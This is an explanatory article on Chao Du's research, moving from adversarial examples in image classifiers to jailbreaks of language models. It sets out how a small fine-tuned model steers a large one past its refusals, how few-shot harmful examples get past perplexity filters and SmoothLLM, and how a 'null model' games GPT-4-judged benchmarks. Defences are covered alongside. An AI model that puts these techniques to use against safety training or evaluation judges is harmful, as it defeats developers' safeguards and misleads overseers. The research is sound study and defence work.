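# Chao Du's research on jailbreaking language models and multimodal agents

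## Chao Du's career and earlier work on adversarial robustness

Chao Du is a machine-learning researcher who works on generative models, reinforcement learning and how attackers can make neural networks misbehave. In 2024 Du co-authored three papers on jailbreaks, meaning inputs or interventions that make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. One attack used small models to steer a large one, another filled the prompt with harmful examples, and a third spread a single altered image through a population of AI agents. These papers build on older research on images that fool classifiers, which Du began studying as a doctoral student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, alongside Tianyu Pang, who has co-authored most of Du's security work since.

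### Career and affiliations

Du earned a B.Eng. at Tsinghua in 2014, in a selective computing programme called the Yao Class, and a doctorate there in 2019 under Jun Zhu and Bo Zhang, according to Du's homepage. Du then held research posts at Alibaba from 2019 to 2022 and at Sea AI Lab from 2022 to 2026, according to French Tech Journal's staff tracker for the start-up AMI Labs. Sea AI Lab belongs to Sea, the Singapore company that owns the shopping platform Shopee.

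Du's current employer is less clear. An April 2026 copy of Du's homepage still lists Du as a senior research scientist at Sea AI Lab. French Tech Journal's organization chart for AMI Labs lists Du as a member of the technical staff in Singapore, but the biography on the journal's profile page still has Du at Sea, and its editors inferred AMI's reporting structure from public announcements and LinkedIn. The move is plausible because the same chart lists Min Lin, a former Sea researcher and a co-author on many of Du's papers, as the head of AMI's Singapore office. Sea also helped fund AMI's US$1.03 billion seed round, which EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reported in March 2026. No confirmation from AMI Labs or Du has surfaced.

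Du's public views on AI safety appear mainly in co-authored papers. Du's homepage lists no talks or interviews. On it, Du expresses a wish to understand "what intelligence is and how it arises". The selected publications there cover generative modelling and reinforcement learning, and include neither the jailbreak papers nor the 2023 paper on adversarial training discussed below. An earlier version of the homepage mentioned work on preventing the malicious use of generative models. Du's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, includes all three jailbreak papers and lists "Trustworthy ML" as an interest.

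The jailbreak papers were team efforts. ML Anthology lists Du third or fourth on each, behind the first authors Xuandong Zhao, Xiaosen Zheng and Xiangming Gu. Pang led the project on the spreading image, which the team named Agent Smith. The recommendations in these papers are therefore weak evidence of Du's personal position. Du's publication count is also uncertain, because ML Anthology's 69 entries appear to include work by namesakes. dblp, a computer-science bibliography, keeps a separate page for papers by people called Chao Du whom it has not yet told apart.

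### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model errs. The textbook case is an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture a probability for every class it knows. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define the attack by two conditions. Given an image $x$ whose correct class is $c^*$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

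$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_{\infty} \leq \epsilon .$$

The first condition requires the most probable class to be wrong. The second limits how much each pixel value can change. Most benchmarks on small images set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. The altered image usually looks the same to people.

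Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such perturbation exists. Nobody can search every possible perturbation, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might fool the model on more images. The standard set, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and the public leaderboard RobustBench uses it to rank models.

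Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard, undefended network that classified 94.78% of clean test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. They offer a geometric explanation. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of cats vary along only about 10 to 20 of these dimensions, depending on the measure, whereas the set of images that the network confidently labels "cat" extends along roughly 3,060. This set comes close to every point in the space, including every picture of a dog, so a tiny change to such a picture is enough to move it into the set. Across 18 networks, robustness rose as the dimension of this set fell, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the dimension is the cause.

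Adversarial training is the main defence: developers attack their own model during training and teach it on the results. The objective has two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty} \leq \epsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right].$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images $x$ and their labels $y$, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The inner maximization finds the permitted perturbation of each training image that increases the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under these perturbations.

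In practice, an algorithm called projected gradient descent approximates the inner search. It starts from a small random change to the image, computes how changing each pixel would affect the loss, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Training recipes typically repeat the update ten times per image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues calculated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that each training iteration therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

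Du's first papers in the field, all with Pang as lead author and Zhu as a co-author, took other approaches. Two from 2018 dealt with the design of the classifier's final layer and with detecting adversarial inputs. In a 2019 paper, the group promoted diversity among the members of an ensemble, so that one perturbation would be less likely to fool them all, and in a 2020 paper it questioned the standard loss function.

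### Better training data from diffusion models

By 2023 the two had moved on to a different bottleneck, the supply of training images. A robust classifier has to correctly classify every point in a small box around each image, and theoretical and experimental work had suggested that this takes far more data than ordinary classification. Some groups added outside photographs, while others generated extra examples with a diffusion model trained only on the original training set. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in steps.

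Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) asked in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* whether a newer diffusion model would improve this second approach. Pang and Zekai Wang, a Sea AI Lab intern from Wuhan University, contributed equally, and Du is third of six authors. The team kept an existing training pipeline almost unchanged and swapped the generator. Generators are usually judged by FID score, which measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, with lower scores better. The old generator scored 3.17 and the new one 1.97, a difference the team could not see by eye.

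The main tests used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The team asked the generator for pictures of a given class, so each picture already had a label. For a set of one million images, they generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth of each class. For larger sets, they kept every image. Each training batch mixed real and generated pictures in a fixed proportion. With one million generated images, a single pass covered 15,000 real pictures and 35,000 generated ones, so it was no longer than a pass over the original training set. The team used this mixture for adversarial training with a loss called TRADES, which balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack.

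The benefit shows most clearly in a problem called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, a longer run rarely hurts. In adversarial training on a small dataset, robustness on the training images keeps climbing while robustness on unseen images peaks early and then declines. Wang and colleagues trained one mid-sized network for 400 passes with different amounts of generated data and recorded its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 twice, at the best checkpoint and at the end:

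| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

With no generated data, the network reached its best checkpoint on pass 91 and then lost nine points. By the end, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. A network trained hundreds of times on the same 50,000 images can fit those images, and the attacks on them, almost perfectly without learning much that applies to new ones. Adding generated images makes this harder. As more are added, accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images. The mid-sized network gained little beyond half a million images, which the authors attributed to its limited capacity. With a larger network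 and longer training, the additional images did help.

With 50 million generated images, the larger network reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The previous best results without outside data were 66.11% and 34.64%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, to 93.25% and 75.22%, although improving one kind of accuracy often lowers the other. The results beat every RobustBench entry that had used outside photographs. Training took too much compute to repeat every experiment, but five runs of one configuration differed by only about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the reported gains.

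It is still unclear why the generated images help. Wang and colleagues attribute the benefit to image quality. When they limited the generator to five denoising steps, the FID score worsened from 1.82 to 35.54 and robust accuracy dropped from 63.35% to 57.78%. Using ten steps recovered most of that loss, though, and further refinement added about half a point. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suspect that quality may not be the essential factor. They found that networks trained on synthetic images concentrate the information they need for classification in fewer internal dimensions, and they connect this with earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. Wang and colleagues had proposed nearly the opposite, that the generated set contains images that are hard to classify robustly.

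Later records build on the recipe, which Huang and colleagues call "arguably the most effective approach to date" against robust overfitting. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 with 300 million synthetic images. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100, using a different network architecture and the images that Wang's team had released. In one of their comparisons, a network trained only on generated images scored 73.56% against a somewhat weaker attack, compared with 56.85% for the same network trained only on real images. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a further gain from a filter, added after training, that suppresses small fluctuations in a network's internal signals. The best published figures are thus around 75% on CIFAR-10, four points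 above the 2023 result, and 44% on CIFAR-100, one or two points above.

Progress has been slow for the effort involved. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model used a little over 10<sup>21</sup>, so the estimate extrapolates by nearly nine orders of magnitude and is highly uncertain. In their small human study, people were also about 90% accurate on attacked images, because roughly one altered image in ten no longer looks like its original label. Part of the remaining gap to 100% therefore comes from how the benchmark defines a valid attack.

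### From misclassified images to jailbreaks

Language models fail in a different way when a jailbreak defeats their safety alignment, the training that makes them refuse harmful requests while staying helpful. Researchers measure jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the jailbreak works according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model.

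In image classification, a program can check the network's answer against the correct label. A reply to a dangerous request is harder to score, because the model might comply in full, give useless instructions, or apologize and then answer anyway. A search for refusal phrases may count useless instructions as a successful attack when a careful reader would not. Attack success rates scored in different ways are therefore hard to compare, even when the models and requests are the same.

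Jailbreaks also lack the limit that adversarial training relies on. The inner maximum in the formula above is taken over a small, well-defined box of perturbations. An attacker who writes a prompt can use any words, at any length the model accepts, and doesn't need to make the text look innocent. Some jailbreaks alter the model's output probabilities instead of the prompt. Developers can train a model on known jailbreaks, but without an equivalent of the box, they can't tell what they have covered. A low attack success rate, like a high robust accuracy, may not hold up against a stronger attack.

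The errors also differ in kind. A classifier that labels a dog as a cat misidentifies the animal, whereas a jailbroken model has often processed the request correctly and is drawing on knowledge acquired before its safety training, but fails to refuse. The stakes are higher because the output may be usable instructions rather than a wrong label.

What an attacker can do depends partly on their access to the model. White-box access means knowing a model's parameters or internal outputs. Most strong attacks on image classifiers assume it, because finding a perturbation requires knowing how the loss responds to each pixel. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has white-box access to it and can also alter it. Companies that keep their models on their own servers usually reveal only the reply's text, and sometimes a few probabilities.

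The older problem returns in its original form in models that take images as well as text, because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with captions. The images that CLIP matched strongly with "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The images it matched strongly with a caption of random letters varied along practically the same number of dimensions as those for the bedroom caption.

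## How a small model can undo a large model's safety training

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and safety alignment works by changing these probabilities. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that most of these changes occur in the first few tokens of an answer. They used this finding to build an attack in which two small models steer a much larger one past its safety training. They first released the paper in January 2024 and presented it at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, in 2025.

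### Where safe and unsafe models differ

The team took a chat model with 7 billion parameters from Meta's Llama 2 family and made an unsafe copy of it. They did this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, in this case harmful questions with answers. The copy answered over 95% of malicious questions. The team then gave both models the same question and the same partial answer, and compared their next-token distributions using a measure called the KL divergence:

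$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

Here $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities that the safe and unsafe models give to token $y$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when tokens that are likely under the safe model are unlikely under the unsafe one.

Suppose a developer trains a model to keep a pancake recipe secret, and only two tokens are possible at each step. Asked for the recipe, the trained model gives "Sorry" a probability of 90% and "Sure" 10%, while an untrained copy gives the reverse. The divergence is $0.9\ln 9 + 0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. Now suppose the answer has begun with "Sure, first mix the eggs with the". The trained model gives "flour" 60% and "milk" 40%, and the copy gives each 50%. The divergence is only about 0.02. The training taught the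 model to decline at the start but hardly changed how it continues a recipe already under way.

In the real models, too, the divergence was highest at the beginning of the answer and then fell, averaged over 500 samples. The safe and unsafe models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens, and the overlap grew as the answer got longer. A safe model that is about to refuse therefore often has the opening of a harmful answer among its next few candidates.

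A 13-billion-parameter safe model diverged more from the unsafe model than the 7-billion-parameter safe model did, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as better resistance to harmful requests. This comparison is less convincing because the unsafe model is a modified copy of the 7-billion-parameter one, so one would expect those two to be more alike regardless of how well the larger model resists harmful requests.

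### Steering a large model with small ones

Fine-tuning can also remove the safety training of a very large model, but that takes a lot of hardware. The weak-to-strong attack needs much less because it fine-tunes only a small model. As the large model writes, the attacker measures how the small unsafe model's word probabilities differ from those of its safe counterpart, and shifts the large model's probabilities in the same direction. The two small models differ strongly at the start of the answer, so the shift makes the large model begin to comply. Later they differ little, so the shift shrinks and the large model continues from its own knowledge. The attack never changes the large model's parameters. Earlier researchers had developed this kind of steering for benign purposes, such as making generated text less toxic.

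Running two 7-billion-parameter helpers beside a 70-billion-parameter target adds about 20% to the computation for each query. Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and measured how often each target complied with and without it:

| Target model | Complied without the attack | Complied under the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 0.2% | 99.2% |
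| Llama-2-13B | 1.3% | 99.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B | 67.7% | 99.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| InternLM-20B | 92.1% | 100.0% |

A much smaller helper, with 1.3 billion parameters, still achieved a 74.0% success rate against Llama-2-70B. When the team used a base model with neither safety training nor harmful fine-tuning as the unsafe helper, the rate was only 35.7%. The near-perfect results therefore depend on the attacker first fine-tuning a small model to be harmful.

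On Llama-2-13B, the weak-to-strong attack differed from simply changing the model's sampling settings more in how harmful the answers were than in how often it succeeded. Changing these settings, which control how the model chooses its tokens, already succeeded in up to 95.9% of cases. But GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave the resulting answers an average harmfulness score of at most 2.64, compared with 3.84 for those from the weak-to-strong attack. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the attack also had a clear lead in success rate over the best alternative, which reached 80.3%.

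Some evidence suggests that the large model contributes knowledge of its own. GPT-4 scored the attacked 70-billion-parameter model's answers at 4.07 and the small unsafe model's at 3.47. The two sets of answers shared little exact wording but were close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. The large model's answers weren't just copies of the small model's, but GPT-4's scores can't establish that the large model's instructions would work better in practice.

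Zhao and colleagues describe the vulnerability as universal across models, but their own baselines make this hard to support. Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama, and the models from Baichuan and InternLM complied with most AdvBench requests before the attack, which mainly made their answers more harmful. A test in other languages had a similar problem, because Llama-2-13B already complied with 78.5% of the Chinese requests. The French results are more informative, because compliance rose from 38.0% to 95.0%. The evidence that the attack can defeat effective safety training therefore comes almost entirely from the 2023 Llama 2 models.

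The attack also needs the target's output probabilities at every step, which companies with closed models rarely reveal in full. Zhao and colleagues did not test any closed models and call an attack on them "theoretically feasible but unverified".

### The proposed defence and the case for publishing

The paper offers one defence, called gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting a model's parameters to make harmful example answers less likely instead of more likely. The team applied 100 such updates to Llama-2-13B, using 200 harmful questions with their answers. The updates barely affected the model's general abilities, with its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems falling from 32.22% to 31.46%.

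The paper is inconsistent about how well the defence worked. Its introduction gives a 20% reduction in the attack success rate. The section on the defence gives reductions of 20 to 40 percentage points for attacks that change the sampling settings, but only 5 to 10 points for the weak-to-strong attack, which would lower its success rate from 99.4% to roughly 90%.

This weak result matters for Zhao and colleagues' argument in favour of publication, because they cite their defence as proof that protection is feasible. They released their code and concede that others could misuse the findings, but they argue that open discussion is needed to reveal the flaws in current safety training, that exposing those flaws lets responsible researchers fix them, and that the long-term benefits outweigh the immediate risk.

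Security researchers usually warn a software vendor privately, so that a patch can reach users before attackers learn of the flaw. Open-weight models don't fit this practice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers have no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Publishing the attack could help Meta protect later models, but not the Llama 2 copies already in circulation.

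On the other hand, the attack gave little new power to people who could already fine-tune models. In the same paper, direct fine-tuning of Llama-2-13B achieved a success rate of 93.7%. The attack added a way to jailbreak the largest models with less computation. The case for publishing is strongest for the diagnosis, which developers can use to identify what to repair. It is weaker for the code, although defenders also need a working attack to test against.

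### Making refusals go deeper

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made a similar diagnosis and named the problem "shallow safety alignment". They explain it with a simple identity. If $x$ is a harmful request, $h$ a harmful answer and $h_1$ the answer's first token, then

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1),$$

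where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $h_{>1}$ is the rest of the answer. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor alone. The second factor may stay high, so anything that gets the model past the first token releases the rest.

Common training methods encourage this shortcut. When a model learns by imitating human examples, it never sees an answer that begins to comply and then refuses, because people don't write such answers. When it learns from rewards for its own answers, it soon opens every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, so training has no chance to penalize what would follow a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues also showed that an opening phrase alone can prevent most harmful answers. An unaligned Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests, but to only 2.1% when they forced it to begin with an apology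 and a refusal.

As a remedy, they further trained Llama-2-7B on 256 artificial examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. They mixed in harmless material to preserve the model's usefulness. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued it in 57.0% of cases and the retrained model in 4.5%. The success rate on AdvBench of an attack that automatically searches for adversarial text fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model became only slightly less helpful in ordinary use.

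Deeper alignment should also help against small-model steering, since the large model could return to refusing once the small model's influence fades. But Qi and colleagues didn't include this attack in their main tests, and their improved model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the idea with a staged training method that suppresses unsafe tokens throughout an answer. The total suppression over the first 128 positions was about three times as strong as with a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow alignment has usually faded, it was still 2.7 times as strong.

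*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) complicates the diagnosis by finding that a model's internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless content deep into an answer, and does so more clearly as the answer grows. The signal is faint at the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when a defender inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So a model may still detect that an answer is harmful while writing it, and a defence can use the signal to interrupt the answer.

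### Protecting models that anyone can alter

A company that runs its own model can enforce such a check, but someone who downloads the model can leave the check out or fine-tune the refusals away. Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. Penalizing changes to the first few tokens largely prevented this, but this works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning, as a company offering fine-tuning as a service does.

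Researchers have therefore tried to make the model itself resist alteration, a property called tamper resistance. Developers of these methods often report that a model withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when outside groups tested such models, they withstood at most several hundred fine-tuning steps. They also argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing it expensive. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

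In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and searched for the most effective version of each. They counted only cases in which the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a damaged model might comply without being useful. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack on it. Five of the models were versions of a Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added published defences.

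If no safeguard reliably survives release, the decision to release matters more. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, recommends widening access in stages, moving to each stage only when the evidence supports it. When the company assessed its own Inkling models, it mainly asked whether releasing their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Casper and colleagues also favour staged access and call for openness about safety methods and evaluations as well as weights.

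### Removing the knowledge itself

The weak-to-strong attack is dangerous because safety training stops the large model from using its harmful knowledge without removing it. A different approach is to keep the model from learning that knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it learns from an enormous body of text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the pipeline they then used a small classifier to choose which of these to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, then fine-tuned them on the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning on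 about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Their unrelated abilities showed no decline.

These models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence that disrupts the model's internal processing of such topics blocked this, but no combination of defences held when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. Filtering should also limit what an attacker gains by steering a large model with a small one, because the large model would have less dangerous knowledge to release. This is an inference from how the attack works, and the small model could still contribute whatever it knows.

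*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens gives a better trade-off than removing whole documents, and that the benefit grows with model size. The experiments stopped at around 7 billion parameters, and the paper warns that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples the filter misses. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining, whereas Zhao and colleagues had tried gradient ascent on a finished model. Using medical knowledge as their test case, they found that a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the combined method needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone.

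Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works for whole scientific fields, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or the willingness to refuse. Whether it works for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported in The Next Web in October that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81%. The released version was still far better at hacking than the previous model, Kimi K3, which had solved only 33.3%. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%, which limits how much the removal could reduce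 the overall risk.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. The removal therefore couldn't affect anything K3 had learned in its original pretraining, which is when O'Brien and colleagues applied their filter. The two scores also aren't a measure of how much fine-tuning would restore the lost skills.

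## Harmful examples in the prompt and the defences they defeated

Small-model steering changes a large model's next-token distribution from outside. An attacker can also shift it through the prompt alone, because language models infer tasks from examples without any change to their parameters. This ability is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt lists "cat: chat", "dog: chien" and "bread: pain", and ends with "milk:", the model will probably answer "lait", even without an instruction to translate into French.

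### From hundreds of examples to a few

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) showed that in-context learning can override safety alignment. The researchers filled a prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant readily answers harmful questions, then added the question they wanted answered. The model still refused after a handful of dialogues, but it increasingly complied as they added more, up to 256 in the tests. Such long prompts had only recently become possible. At the start of 2023 a model could take in about 4,000 tokens, roughly a long essay, and by April 2024 some could take in a million.

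The model's resistance fell along a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples weakened it by about the same proportion. Performance on harmless tasks improved along the same kind of curve, which suggests that the jailbreak is ordinary in-context learning and hard to remove without harming a useful skill. Larger models often needed fewer examples. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model to refuse such prompts, the attack still worked but needed more examples. Classifying and modifying prompts before they reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

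Most open-weight models of the time couldn't take prompts that long. In *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, Zheng, Pang, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether a few examples would be enough. The paper came out in June 2024 and appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later that year. A few plain examples had almost no effect on Llama-2-7B, so the team's attack combines automatically selected examples with text that imitates the conversation's structure. Its success rate on harmful requests was above 80%, and mostly above 95%, on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, even when the team added well-known defences.

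### What the defences assumed

Many automated jailbreaks of 2023 added a string of characters, found by trial and error, to a harmful request. The strings usually look like gibberish. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tried to catch them with a perplexity filter, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

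$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the prompt's tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10, and at one in ten thousand it would be 10,000. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. A windowed version scores short stretches separately, so that a short burst of gibberish isn't masked by fluent text around it.

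The filter caught nearly all the optimized strings. It also blocked an average of 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, depending on the version, which Jain and colleagues considered too many for the filter to be used on its own. When they made the attack favour more fluent strings, the attack lost most of its effectiveness. They left open whether filters were inherently stronger for text than for images or whether the search algorithms at the time were weak.

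Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, exploited a different property of these strings, their fragility. Changing a tenth of a string's characters could push the success rate below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, randomly alters some characters in every copy, and runs the model on all of them. A program checks which replies comply with a harmful request and takes a majority vote. The user receives one of the replies that agree with the majority. If $\alpha$ is the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model, and the copies are independent, the defence works with probability

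$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

for $N$ copies. With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, that is 94%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it is only 6%, so voting makes matters worse when most altered copies still work. The defence also costs several model runs per question, and ordinary users get answers to slightly garbled prompts, which lowers their quality somewhat.

Readable examples violate both assumptions. They are mostly natural language, so their perplexity is unremarkable. A model can also understand an example with a few wrong letters, much as a person can, and if one example suffers badly the others still convey the pattern. The table gives Zheng and colleagues' success rates on Llama-2-7B, as judged by Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize harmful content:

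| Added defence | Two examples | Four examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 96% | 96% |
| Perplexity filter | 58% | 96% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM, inserting characters | 10% | 56% | 88% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing scattered characters | 4% | 76% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, replacing a block of characters | 2% | 66% | 86% |

The perplexity filter made no difference. SmoothLLM worked well against attacks with two examples, but attacks with eight succeeded at least 80% of the time at every level of alteration tested. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later study of Google's models, found the same limit to perplexity filtering, which worked extremely well against unreadable attacks but poorly against readable ones.

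These results come from 50 requests and mostly from small open-weight models of 2023 and 2024, although the attack also succeeded 86% of the time on a 2023 version of GPT-4. The success rates depend heavily on the judge. In the two-example test where SmoothLLM replaced scattered characters, the rate was 90% using a search for refusal phrases but 4% using Llama Guard. Many replies apparently contained neither a stock refusal nor anything harmful. The team also stopped each answer after 100 tokens in the main tests, so the judges scored little more than the opening.

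### Fooling the judge

Language-model judges can also be fooled. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, which appeared at the 2025 ICLR conference, Zheng, Pang, Du and colleagues (2024) built a "null model", a program that returns the same irrelevant text whatever the question. They ran it on three benchmarks in which GPT-4 grades the answers of chat models. On AlpacaEval 2.0 it won 86.5% of comparisons after an adjustment for answer length, while the best verified model at the time had won 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.96.

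Texts that merely argued for a high grade won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text imitated the layout of the grading form, so GPT-4 confused the submitted answer with the material it was supposed to compare. The few-shot jailbreak exploits a similar confusion, since a model receives the conversation's structure and the user's words as one stream of text. A perplexity filter again failed to catch the cheat reliably. Publishing reworded forms while keeping the real one secret didn't help either.

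These benchmarks measure quality, not harmfulness, so the result doesn't show that published attack success rates are wrong. The danger is greatest when an automated search keeps whatever a judge scores highly, because the search may find ways to fool the judge instead of the target.

### Training against an attacker that learns

Du later tried to improve the defence. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a NeurIPS paper with Du as the fourth of seven authors, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of adversarial training to jailbreaks. Because the permitted prompts were not limited to a small set that could be searched, the team used a second language model to look for attacks.

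First, GPT-4o extracted strategies from ten research papers on jailbreaks. An attacker model applied them to a pool of about 4,000 harmful requests, and two judge models decided which attempts had worked. The attacker analysed its failures, proposed new strategies and trained on its successes. The team then froze the attacker and trained the defender to refuse the successful prompts, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it useful, before repeating the cycle.

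The defender started as a model that other researchers had hardened with a method called Circuit Breakers. On 100 requests held out from training, with eight attempts at each, the untrained attacker succeeded 55% of the time and the trained one 73%. The defender's first update cut this to 4%. Further training raised the attacker's success rate to 9%, and the defender's second update reduced it to 7%. Fiction and role-playing made up about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round and under 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions became more common.

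Two rounds are too few to show that the process can continue for a model's lifetime. The team also used the same automatic judges in training and in these tests, so the tests could miss errors that the judges made in both. One attack left out of training still succeeded 38% of the time, down from 100%. The defender's average score on general abilities stayed at about 56%, but school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 68.5% and instruction-following from 60.1% to 54.1%, while other scores rose. The loop also produces a stronger attack tool, since the attacker improved from 39% to 60% against a different hardened model that was not used in the training.

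### Testing with attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because its developers tested it against old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere chose attacks to suit each of 12 published defences and ran them with ample computation. Their automated attacks propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to write better prompts. Several use a language model to write the prompts, which are therefore often fluent. Jain and colleagues had tested their filter against much cruder searches.

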